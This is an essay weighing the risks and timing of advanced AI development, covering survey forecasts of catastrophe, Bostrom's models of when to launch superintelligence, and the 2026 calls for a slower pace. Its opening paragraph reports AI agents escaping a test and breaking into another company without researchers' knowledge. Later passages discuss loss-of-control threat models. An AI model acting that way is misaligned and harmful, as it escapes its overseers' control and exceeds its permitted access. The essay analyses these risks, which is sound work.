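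Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. Hundreds of AI agents had worked together to reach the open internet, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek news site Insider.gr. The option model still partly applies, because the damage was recoverable and the developers could learn from it, but it fully applies only if the effects of a failed experiment stay inside the laboratory.

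### What follows from having no precedent

Tyler Cowen argued in a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution that radical uncertainty about AI is compatible with going ahead. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and he thought nobody could foresee what AI would do either. He concluded that every specific prediction is unlikely, including extinction. He suspected that people talk themselves into expecting doom because destruction is much easier to describe than how a complicated world keeps working. Cowen supported AI safety work and had funded some of it. But he thought the long period of slow technological change was ending anyway, and that anyone given the choice again would still choose the printing press, despite the wars of religion that followed it.

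Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill all humans. That wouldn't make the probability of that outcome 1%, because the length of the list depends on how finely its author divides the possibilities.

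He also considers whether history gives a reassuring base rate. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times in the human family, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one, and the earlier one disappeared each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a short record by adding one to the number of times something has happened, then dividing by the number of opportunities plus two. It gives a risk of 1 in 102, or about 1%, from the inventions and 13 in 14, or 93%, from the species. Someone who gave the species only a 10% chance of being the right comparison would still put the overall risk at about 10%. However, neither comparison is close. The printing press could not act by itself, and the earlier species did not build their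 successors. Some of those species disappeared partly by evolving into their successors.

Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, which he says comes from thinking about the question at length. He adds that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same problem as the list of a hundred alien motives: the probability depends on how the outcomes are listed, and a totally ignorant person has no reason to choose one list over another. That person would give extinction 50% if the list were extinction and survival, but 33% if it were extinction, survival in a worse world and survival in a better one.

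The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also replied to Cowen, thought radical uncertainty was a reason to expect disaster. He argued that the world suits humans because humans have been the most intelligent beings shaping it. If something more intelligent took over, with goals drawn from all those a mind could have, most of the resulting worlds would contain little that people value. He agreed with Cowen about nearly every past invention and considered the direct risks of the AI of 2023 acceptable. But he would not board a plane he was only 90% sure would land safely, and would work on making a safer one instead.

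Mowshowitz's argument is stronger than a list of stories because it includes a mechanism, the loss of human control. But Mowshowitz also counts possibilities as if one were picked at random, whereas developers train models on human writing and reject those that behave badly. Whether that is enough to give a very capable AI acceptable goals is an engineering question, and we can't answer it just by knowing that most possible minds are alien.

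### Whether both ends widen equally

A lack of precedent is a good reason to be less confident that AI will have only moderate effects, but it does not show that the probability taken from moderate outcomes should be split equally between very good and very bad ones. Suppose futures are scored from 0, for extinction, to 100, for the best possible, and someone who knows nothing about AI treats every score as equally likely. Their average is then 50. If they would have expected 80 without AI, this is a drop of 30 points, and if they would have expected 20, it is a gain of 30.

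Whether the average stays the same also depends on what "equally" means. A forecaster might think AI is as likely to double incomes as to halve them. If incomes start at 100, the possible results are 200 and 50, and the average is 125. If the forecaster becomes less certain and allows for a factor of five in either direction, the possible results are 500 and 20, and the average rises to 260. A forecaster who instead adds and subtracts equal amounts will always get an average of 100, yet both can say that they treat good and bad outcomes alike.

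Cowen's remark that it is easier to destroy than to create suggests why the range might widen more at the bad end. He presents it as a reason to distrust pessimistic arguments, because stories of destruction are easy to tell. But if destruction is also easier to carry out, a new source of power raises the chance of disaster more than the chance of an equally large improvement. Mowshowitz agrees that destruction is easier, although he says that people worried about AI hardly ever rely on this point. How much easier it is depends on the case. An engineered virus could spread in weeks while a vaccine took months to test, but a good medicine can save lives for centuries.

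Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason for reassurance, but it doesn't justify any particular level of alarm either. Showing that the average is unchanged requires evidence about how AI behaves and how people respond to it.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers about the long-run effects of AI since 2016. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before almost two years of rapid progress. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

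Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question in the 2023 survey, with an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The median therefore doubled, while the average rose by only about two percentage points. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion near the middle of the group could move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

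These figures cover only the bad end of the range, but in the 2023 survey Grace and colleagues also asked about both ends. They told respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The 2,704 respondents answered as follows.

| Impact on humanity | Average | Median |
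|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as a fast rise in human flourishing | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The average respondent gave extremely good outcomes about two and a half times the probability of extremely bad ones. Some of this difference may be because the good category is easier to reach. Its example, rapid growth in flourishing, could happen without coming anywhere near the best possible future, whereas the bad category's example, extinction, is close to the worst thing most people can imagine.

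The wording also affected the probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. The average was 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes, but 16.2% when they answered a separate question about extinction or a similar loss of power. Extinction or a similar loss of power should count as extremely bad, so the second figure should not be so much higher. Perhaps people give a disaster more weight when it is the only outcome in the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* calls the 2023 finding robust because the median was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the fourth. That is true of the median, but expected value depends on the average, which nearly doubled.

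Hopes and fears usually go together, according to AI Impacts. In 2023, about a third of all respondents were optimists who still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. We can't infer from this how many people gave substantial weight to both extremes. An optimist might expect outcomes that are merely good, and a pessimist who allows for an extremely good outcome might think extinction very unlikely. We can't infer it from the medians either. At least half of respondents gave extremely good outcomes a 10% chance or more, and at least half gave extremely bad ones 5% or more, but in principle these could be different people.

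Other surveys have produced very different results because their respondents and questions differed. Responsible AI UK describes a survey in which researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. Someone can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a 10% chance, so this result does not contradict the AI Impacts figures. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power was 50.5% before the discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the 2023 survey partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in wording.

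Even careful respondents can give answers that are hard to reconcile. In the 2023 survey, their median date for machines that could do every task was 69 years earlier than for machines that could do every occupation. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2023 gap as a framing effect. If wording can move a date by half a century, it can probably also move judgements about how good or bad the future will be. The paper also warns that people who work on AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve.

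### Personal uncertainty and disagreement

Survey forecasts can range widely even if every respondent is certain. Suppose one forecaster is sure that AI will lead to an outcome of 160, and another is sure of 40. Weighting their forecasts equally gives an even chance of each outcome, with an average of 100 and a variance of 3,600.

The variance of a pooled forecast is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance between their averages. If the optimist gives an even chance of 130 or 190, and the pessimist an even chance of 10 or 70, each forecast has a variance of 900. The pooled variance is 4,500, and four-fifths of it comes from their disagreement. Someone who trusts both forecasters equally may reasonably adopt the pooled forecast as their own, but neither forecaster expects such a wide range.

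Surveys that ask each person for one expected outcome measure only disagreement between people. Of the 103 AI researchers the publication Cybernews surveyed in October 2026, 48.5% expected a very or fairly good long-term effect on humanity and 9.7% an extremely negative one, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The 9.7% is a share of people, whereas the similar 9% that AI Impacts found for extremely bad outcomes in 2023 is an average of probabilities. The Cybernews figure would be the same whether the other respondents thought disaster impossible or gave it a 40% chance.

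The average also depends on how forecasts are pooled. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two steps behind the usual charts of when AI will reach various milestones. Analysts first fit a complete probability distribution to each person's few answers, then combine the distributions, and both steps require judgement. Combining forecasts of disaster requires judgement too. If one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the two odds and take the square root, which gives a probability of about 9%.

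*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a competition on forecasting AI, argues that averages mislead when people's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. It divides the path to a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI into six steps, all of which have to happen. If even one step is very unlikely, so is the catastrophe, and many combinations of plausible numbers therefore give a low risk. In a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, the average direct estimate of the risk was 23.2%, and multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%. But the essay's best estimate is 1.6%, and it concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

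Even if the point about low-risk worlds is correct, the average still matters. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 40%. The risk is then probably 1%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 16.6%, which is what matters to someone who must decide now. Because catastrophe either happens or doesn't, the outcomes are no more spread out than if everyone knew the risk was exactly 16.6%. Uncertainty about the probability matters mainly when people can reduce it before deciding. The essay therefore recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, which is good advice if the answer could arrive in time.

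### Why these forecasts do not give an average value

To average the 2023 answers, someone has to decide how good or bad each category is. Suppose "extremely good" is worth 10, "good on balance" 1, "roughly neutral" 0 and "bad on balance" −1. Using the average probabilities, the expected value of AI is as follows.

| Value of "extremely bad" | Expected value |
|---|---|
| −10 | 1.5 |
| −27 | about 0 |
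| −100 | −6.6 |

Two people could accept every probability in the survey and still disagree about whether AI is good on average. The gains and losses cancel only if extremely bad outcomes are almost exactly 27 times as far below neutral as ordinary bad ones, and nothing in the answers supports that number. Each category also covers outcomes of very different sizes. If a small part of the "extremely good" or "extremely bad" category contains vastly larger effects, that part may dominate the average or leave it undefined.

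Surveys about catastrophe have the same problem. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10% if there are no further safeguards. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost over $100 billion. AI Impacts' median for extinction or a similar loss of power is also 10%, but $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of American GDP.

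Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check but are weaker evidence of its value. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Two people who agree on the date could still disagree about whether reaching that milestone would be good, and a pessimist might think an earlier date more dangerous.

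AI experts also have no special authority over how much a good future is worth. Portfolio reports that in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Experts may be more optimistic because they understand the technology better, because they benefit from it more, or both, and the survey does not separate these explanations.

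A positive average would not be enough to justify faster development, because respondents to the AI Impacts question assumed that the machines would exist. On the scale above, an expected value of 1.5 would be an improvement for someone who expected 1 without the machines, but a loss for someone who expected 2.

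## Whether the cautious path is the less risky one

Disliking a wide range of outcomes is a reason for caution only if caution makes the range narrower. In many of the examples so far, the cautious course led to a guaranteed outcome, such as 100 units of value or 100 years of life, but nobody has that option in reality. If people never build advanced AI, they will still die of old age, and a war or a pandemic could still destroy civilisation.

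*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers when people should launch AI far more capable than themselves. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

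### A cutoff of 97%

In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average remaining life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

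which is true for any x below 97.1%. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33.3%.

The result depends mostly on the size of the gain. If success had only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise added 20 years, the average life after a success would still be 194 years, and the cutoff would be 79%. The unlikely but enormous benefit dominates the average, as extreme outcomes do in a fat-tailed distribution.

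At a risk of 97.1%, average remaining life is 40 years with or without AI, but AI makes the outcomes far more spread out, with a 2.9% chance of a very long life and a 97.1% chance of immediate death. Bostrom recognises that most people dislike such gambles, and says that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He therefore adds risk aversion over years of life, with γ = 0.26, a typical value from health economics studies. His formulas give the following cutoffs for a choice between launching now and never launching.

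| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally (γ = 0) | 97% |
| γ = 0.26 | 93% |
| γ = 0.9 | 30% |
| γ = 0, future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good after a successful launch | 72% |
| The same, with γ = 0.26 | 61% |

Discounting lowers the cutoff much more than Bostrom's risk aversion does. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. The 97% figure therefore applies to people who care as much about a year of life a thousand years from now as about next year.

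A γ of 0.26 also implies very mild risk aversion. Someone with that value would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining life, and many people would probably refuse much better odds. The studies behind this estimate fitted curves to people's choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody has observed choices about living for a thousand years. Bostrom tests values from 0.15 to 0.35, but the γ = 0.9 row shows that stronger risk aversion would change the answer completely.

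### How long to wait

Besides launching now or never, people could delay the launch and use the time to make AI safer. Bostrom next assumes that the risk of a disastrous launch falls by a constant percentage each year, while people keep dying at the ordinary rate. With no discounting or risk aversion, the best delays are as follows:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
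|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves quickly, people soon have little left to gain from waiting. If it hardly improves, waiting leads to more deaths and barely reduces the risk.

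In the case with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%. At that point, another year of safety work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during the year, and each would lose an 81% chance of a very long life. These two effects almost cancel, and the extra year that everyone else would be sure to live makes up the small difference. The delay raises average remaining life from 700 years to about 910.

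This delay narrows the range of outcomes, but about 21% of the people now alive would die while waiting, and the rest would still face an 18.6% risk at launch. Waiting therefore replaces part of the chance of extinction with deaths that are almost certain. A planner who dislikes spread in the number of deaths has a reason to wait longer than Bostrom's averages suggest.

The risk aversion in Bostrom's model has a modest effect in the same direction. He compares the best delays with and without it in a version that discounts at 3% a year and makes life twice as good after a successful launch. With a 50% risk and safety progress of 10% a year, setting the risk-aversion parameter γ to 0.26 lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4. With a 20% risk, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 1.1 years. With a 5% risk, launching at once remains best.

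### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have one, they can run it in a confined setting, examine how it works and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about a year after that, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

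Bostrom concludes that people should often develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk is 50% when the system first exists. Researchers halve it in six months and cut it by another third over the following year, but after that it falls by only 5% a year. On his assumptions about lifespans, without discounting, the best pause is 18 months, by which time the risk is 16.7%.

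Now suppose people also took five more years to develop the system, and safety work during that time reduced the initial risk by 10% a year. The risk at launch would be 9.8% instead of 16.7%, but average remaining life would fall from about 1,125 years to 1,079, because more people would die before the launch. That is why Bostrom thinks it can be worth speeding up the early stages to reach the period when a pause is most productive.

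Developers can also use a pause to learn how dangerous the system is. In another of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose developers think this risk is equally likely to be 5% or 80%, an average of 42.5%. Their estimate falls to 18% if the system passes a test and rises to 76% if it fails. They can then launch sooner after a pass or keep working after a failure. Bostrom warns that testing helps only if developers are willing to change their decision based on the results.

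The best length of delay also depends on how death rates change in the meantime. Bostrom says that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than ten years do today. But AI systems that fall just short of superintelligence might also help people make biological weapons or start wars, which would make waiting more dangerous. He thinks death rates are more likely to rise in this way than to fall in the short term, because new medical treatments take years to reach most people.

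Waiting would harm some people more than others. Suppose superintelligence would add only 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with eight years left would live longer on average with a launch if the risk of it killing them were below 71%. For someone with 60 years left, the risk would have to be below 25%. Bostrom points out that a government that gave extra weight to the interests of the old, sick and poor would therefore launch earlier.

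### Why the cutoffs are higher than Jones's

Jones's planner accepts a risk of only a few per cent in exchange for enormous wealth. Bostrom's figures are higher partly because he considers longer lives, and extra years lose value much more slowly than extra consumption does. Bostrom's γ of 0.26 applies to years of life and Jones's γ of 2 to consumption, so the two values don't contradict each other.

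For a doubled lifespan, with fixed births and no discounting, Jones's cutoff is 50%, and Bostrom's formula gives the same figure. Most of the gap between 50% and 97% comes from assuming that superintelligence would multiply remaining life by 35 instead of two.

Bostrom also takes a person-affecting perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose we also counted 80 billion future people who would each live for 80 years if humanity survived, with or without superintelligence. That adds 800 years of future life per person now alive, and the cutoff falls from 97% to 62%. With ten trillion future people, it would be about 1.3%. But if superintelligence also multiplied future people's lifespans by 35, the cutoff would return to 97%, so counting them favours caution only to the extent that their lives would have been good without superintelligence.

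### The critics

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, strongly objects to Bostrom leaving out future generations. Bostrom clearly states that he is doing so, but Häggström accuses him of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying would benefit people who cared only about those now alive. Bostrom has said that he does not endorse this perspective all things considered, and that it may be part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the calculations, and the conclusion of Bostrom's paper opens by repeating the restriction. But the surgery analogy and "swift to harbor, slow to berth" are easy to quote without the restriction, so people could still mistake them for his overall judgement.

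Häggström also thinks the models leave out most of what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. People care about their descendants and about whether humanity continues, but Bostrom's discussion of concern for others covers only people now alive. He adds that launching superintelligence would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. This weakens the surgery analogy, since a surgeon normally gets the patient's consent first.

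Another objection starts from Bostrom's footnote that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% very long lives. Almost everyone would find that plan appalling, yet the 97% chance of extinction seems worse to anyone who cares about the future at all because, as Parfit argued, survivors could rebuild.

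Bostrom replied that he never called a 97% risk acceptable. The figure is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and his later models include other considerations. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. He added that even a lottery that gave everyone equal chances would produce very unequal results, which some people think is bad in itself.

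These replies explain why someone might reject the second plan and not the first, but they don't answer the point about rebuilding, which concerns the value of the outcomes rather than how they come about. The objection also applies to the later models, since in some of them the best choice is to launch while the risk is still well above 10%.

### Risk while waiting and risk at the launch

Someone who does care about humanity's long-term future can ask how long to wait. Bostrom cites a model that Binder published in 2021, in which the only goal is for humanity to survive and launch superintelligence successfully. Waiting carries a constant background risk of extinction from other causes, while the launch carries a one-time risk that falls as safety improves. In this model, people should wait only while the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the yearly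 background risk.

If the background risk is b a year and the launch risk falls continuously at a rate r, that happens when the launch risk reaches

b / (b + r).

The table shows the results for an initial launch risk of 50% that falls at 10% a year.

| Background risk of extinction per year | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
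| 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |

The last row is close to Bostrom's result because 2.5% is the yearly risk of death in his model. A person's yearly risk of death is probably much higher than humanity's yearly risk of extinction, so people who care mainly about humanity's survival should usually wait longer than those who care only about people now alive. In the earlier example, five more years of development reduced average lifespans. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the same five years would raise the chance of reaching a good future from 83% to 90%.

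In Binder's model, if the risk of launching superintelligence never fell, waiting would only add background risk, so humanity should launch at once even at a 90% risk. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that only superintelligence can end the background risk. If better vaccines and fewer nuclear weapons could reduce it instead, a society that never launched might survive for a very long time.

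AI creates risks before anyone launches a superintelligence. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which adds up over time, from the danger of each step to a more capable model. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so it leaves the danger from the steps unchanged and increases the danger that adds up over time, unless people use the extra months to make AI safer.

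Suppose development takes 18 months. Existing models add 0.01 a month to the cumulative hazard, and the steps add 0.2 in total. The sum is 0.38, which corresponds to a 32% chance of catastrophe. Taking 36 months with no improvement in safety would raise the sum to 0.56 and the chance to 43%. If the slower pace allowed research that halved both hazards throughout, the chance would be 24%.

Gan also studies a proposal from the AI Futures Project to limit the existential risk that each leading company creates, for example to 1% a month. A company that stayed exactly at that limit would run a total risk of about 17% over 18 months and 26% over 30 months. A monthly limit is a poor substitute for a limit on total risk, because a slow company could stay within it and still create more total risk than a fast one.

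In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. A laboratory could instead first devote all its computing power to safety, then follow its original development path. Because computing power keeps growing, a laboratory that started on that path a year late could use an eighth of its total for capability research instead of half, and put the rest into safety. In one version, this lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8% but also reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13%.

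These results depend on how much a month of research improves safety, which Gan says nobody has measured. In Gan's model, danger also rises with capability, so a later pause means spending the extra months alongside a more dangerous system. Bostrom prefers a late pause because research should be more productive then. Both effects could be real, and the best time to pause depends on which is larger.

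### How a delay could make things worse

A careful developer that waits may let a careless one go first. Suppose the leading developer could launch now with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or in a year with a 5% risk, while its rival would launch with a 30% risk. Waiting lowers the overall risk only if the rival has less than a 20% chance of launching first.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader six months ahead of its nearest rival and finds that the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it. This figure partly reflects the model's assumption that catching up takes a year. In practice, the rival could overtake the leader much sooner if it steals the leader's work or already knows how to reproduce it.

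Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to secret military programmes or to countries with weaker safeguards. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and then use it for other purposes. A temporary pause might also become permanent, so that people never got the benefits of superintelligence.

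These failures would change the range of outcomes differently. A sudden jump after the pause would make outcomes less predictable, and lasting tyranny could add one worse than extinction. A permanent ban would remove the best outcomes that depend on superintelligence and leave people exposed to every other danger. Even a pause that usually worked might not reduce the overall risk. If it had a 70% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 4% and a 30% chance of raising it to 24%, the overall risk would stay at 10%.

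How a pause is carried out therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the military. An international ban with effective inspections could deal with that problem, but would be the hardest to lift and might lead towards a global police state. He also suggests a limited agreement in which American and Chinese projects suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors to check that the data centres are idle.

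The list gives possible harms of a pause but not their probabilities, so it can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Several of these harms could also happen without a pause. Governments already have military reasons to develop AI in secret, and a race with no pause could also end in tyranny.

### Making bad outcomes less bad

Some precautions leave the pace of AI unchanged, such as strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend this kind of resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. They oppose relying on restrictions that would leave powerful AI with a few organisations, partly because a failure or theft at one of them could then do great damage.

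The earlier gamble had an even chance of 40 or 160. Suppose a slower pace would halve both the loss and the gain, while resilience would halve only the loss but lower both outcomes by 5 units.

| | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Average | Certainty equivalent, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 40 | 160 | 100 | 64 |
| Slower pace | 70 | 130 | 100 | 91.0 |
| Resilience | 65 | 155 | 110 | 91.6 |

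Resilience leaves a wider range of possible outcomes than the slower pace does, yet even a fairly risk-averse person slightly prefers it. It also appeals to someone who cares only about the average outcome. Resilience measures include backup systems for hospitals, stockpiles of medical supplies and better defences against cyberattacks, all of which would also be useful in disasters unrelated to AI.

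The comparison holds only if people can recover from the bad outcome. Resilience can shorten a power cut or contain an epidemic, but it can't help after extinction, and it may not stop an AI that is trying to defeat it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such an AI a much more speculative danger than Bostrom does. People who disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about this can still support resilience, but they will want other precautions too.

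### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

The leading AI companies began to favour some delay in 2026. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement to pause. But the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their general release, and people were talking about "pacing the frontier", a phrase from an open letter calling for a slower pace.

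On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours. According to Gan, Amodei argued that slower gains in capability could provide another year or two to test AI, study how it works internally and make it pursue the goals its developers intend.

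Citing safety and security concerns, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

In UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and a model more closely aligned with human values. The article also reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

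This delay is close to Bostrom's idea of a leading developer using up its own lead, but it comes earlier than the stage he thinks most productive. Anthropic's researchers will spend it studying existing models, because the next one does not exist yet. Amodei also wants a law requiring every company to assess risks before each training run and submit to outside testing. Such a law would make a careful company less likely to lose its place to a careless one, at least within the United States.

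The companies may have had commercial motives too. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation in EconoTimes, asks whether the September calls were a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before it announced its delay. A company that benefits from a slower pace may still be right that slowing down is safer, but its support is weaker evidence of danger.

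The reasons reported for these steps are more time for safety research, better security and closer alignment with human values. All of them concern making harm less likely, so they would persuade even someone who cared only about the average outcome, not the range of possible outcomes.

A proposal from OpenAI comes closest to narrowing the range of outcomes. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. Such a limit could rule out some of the best outcomes along with some of the worst. But someone could support it without objecting to a wide range of outcomes, because they expected AI beyond the limit to do more harm than good.
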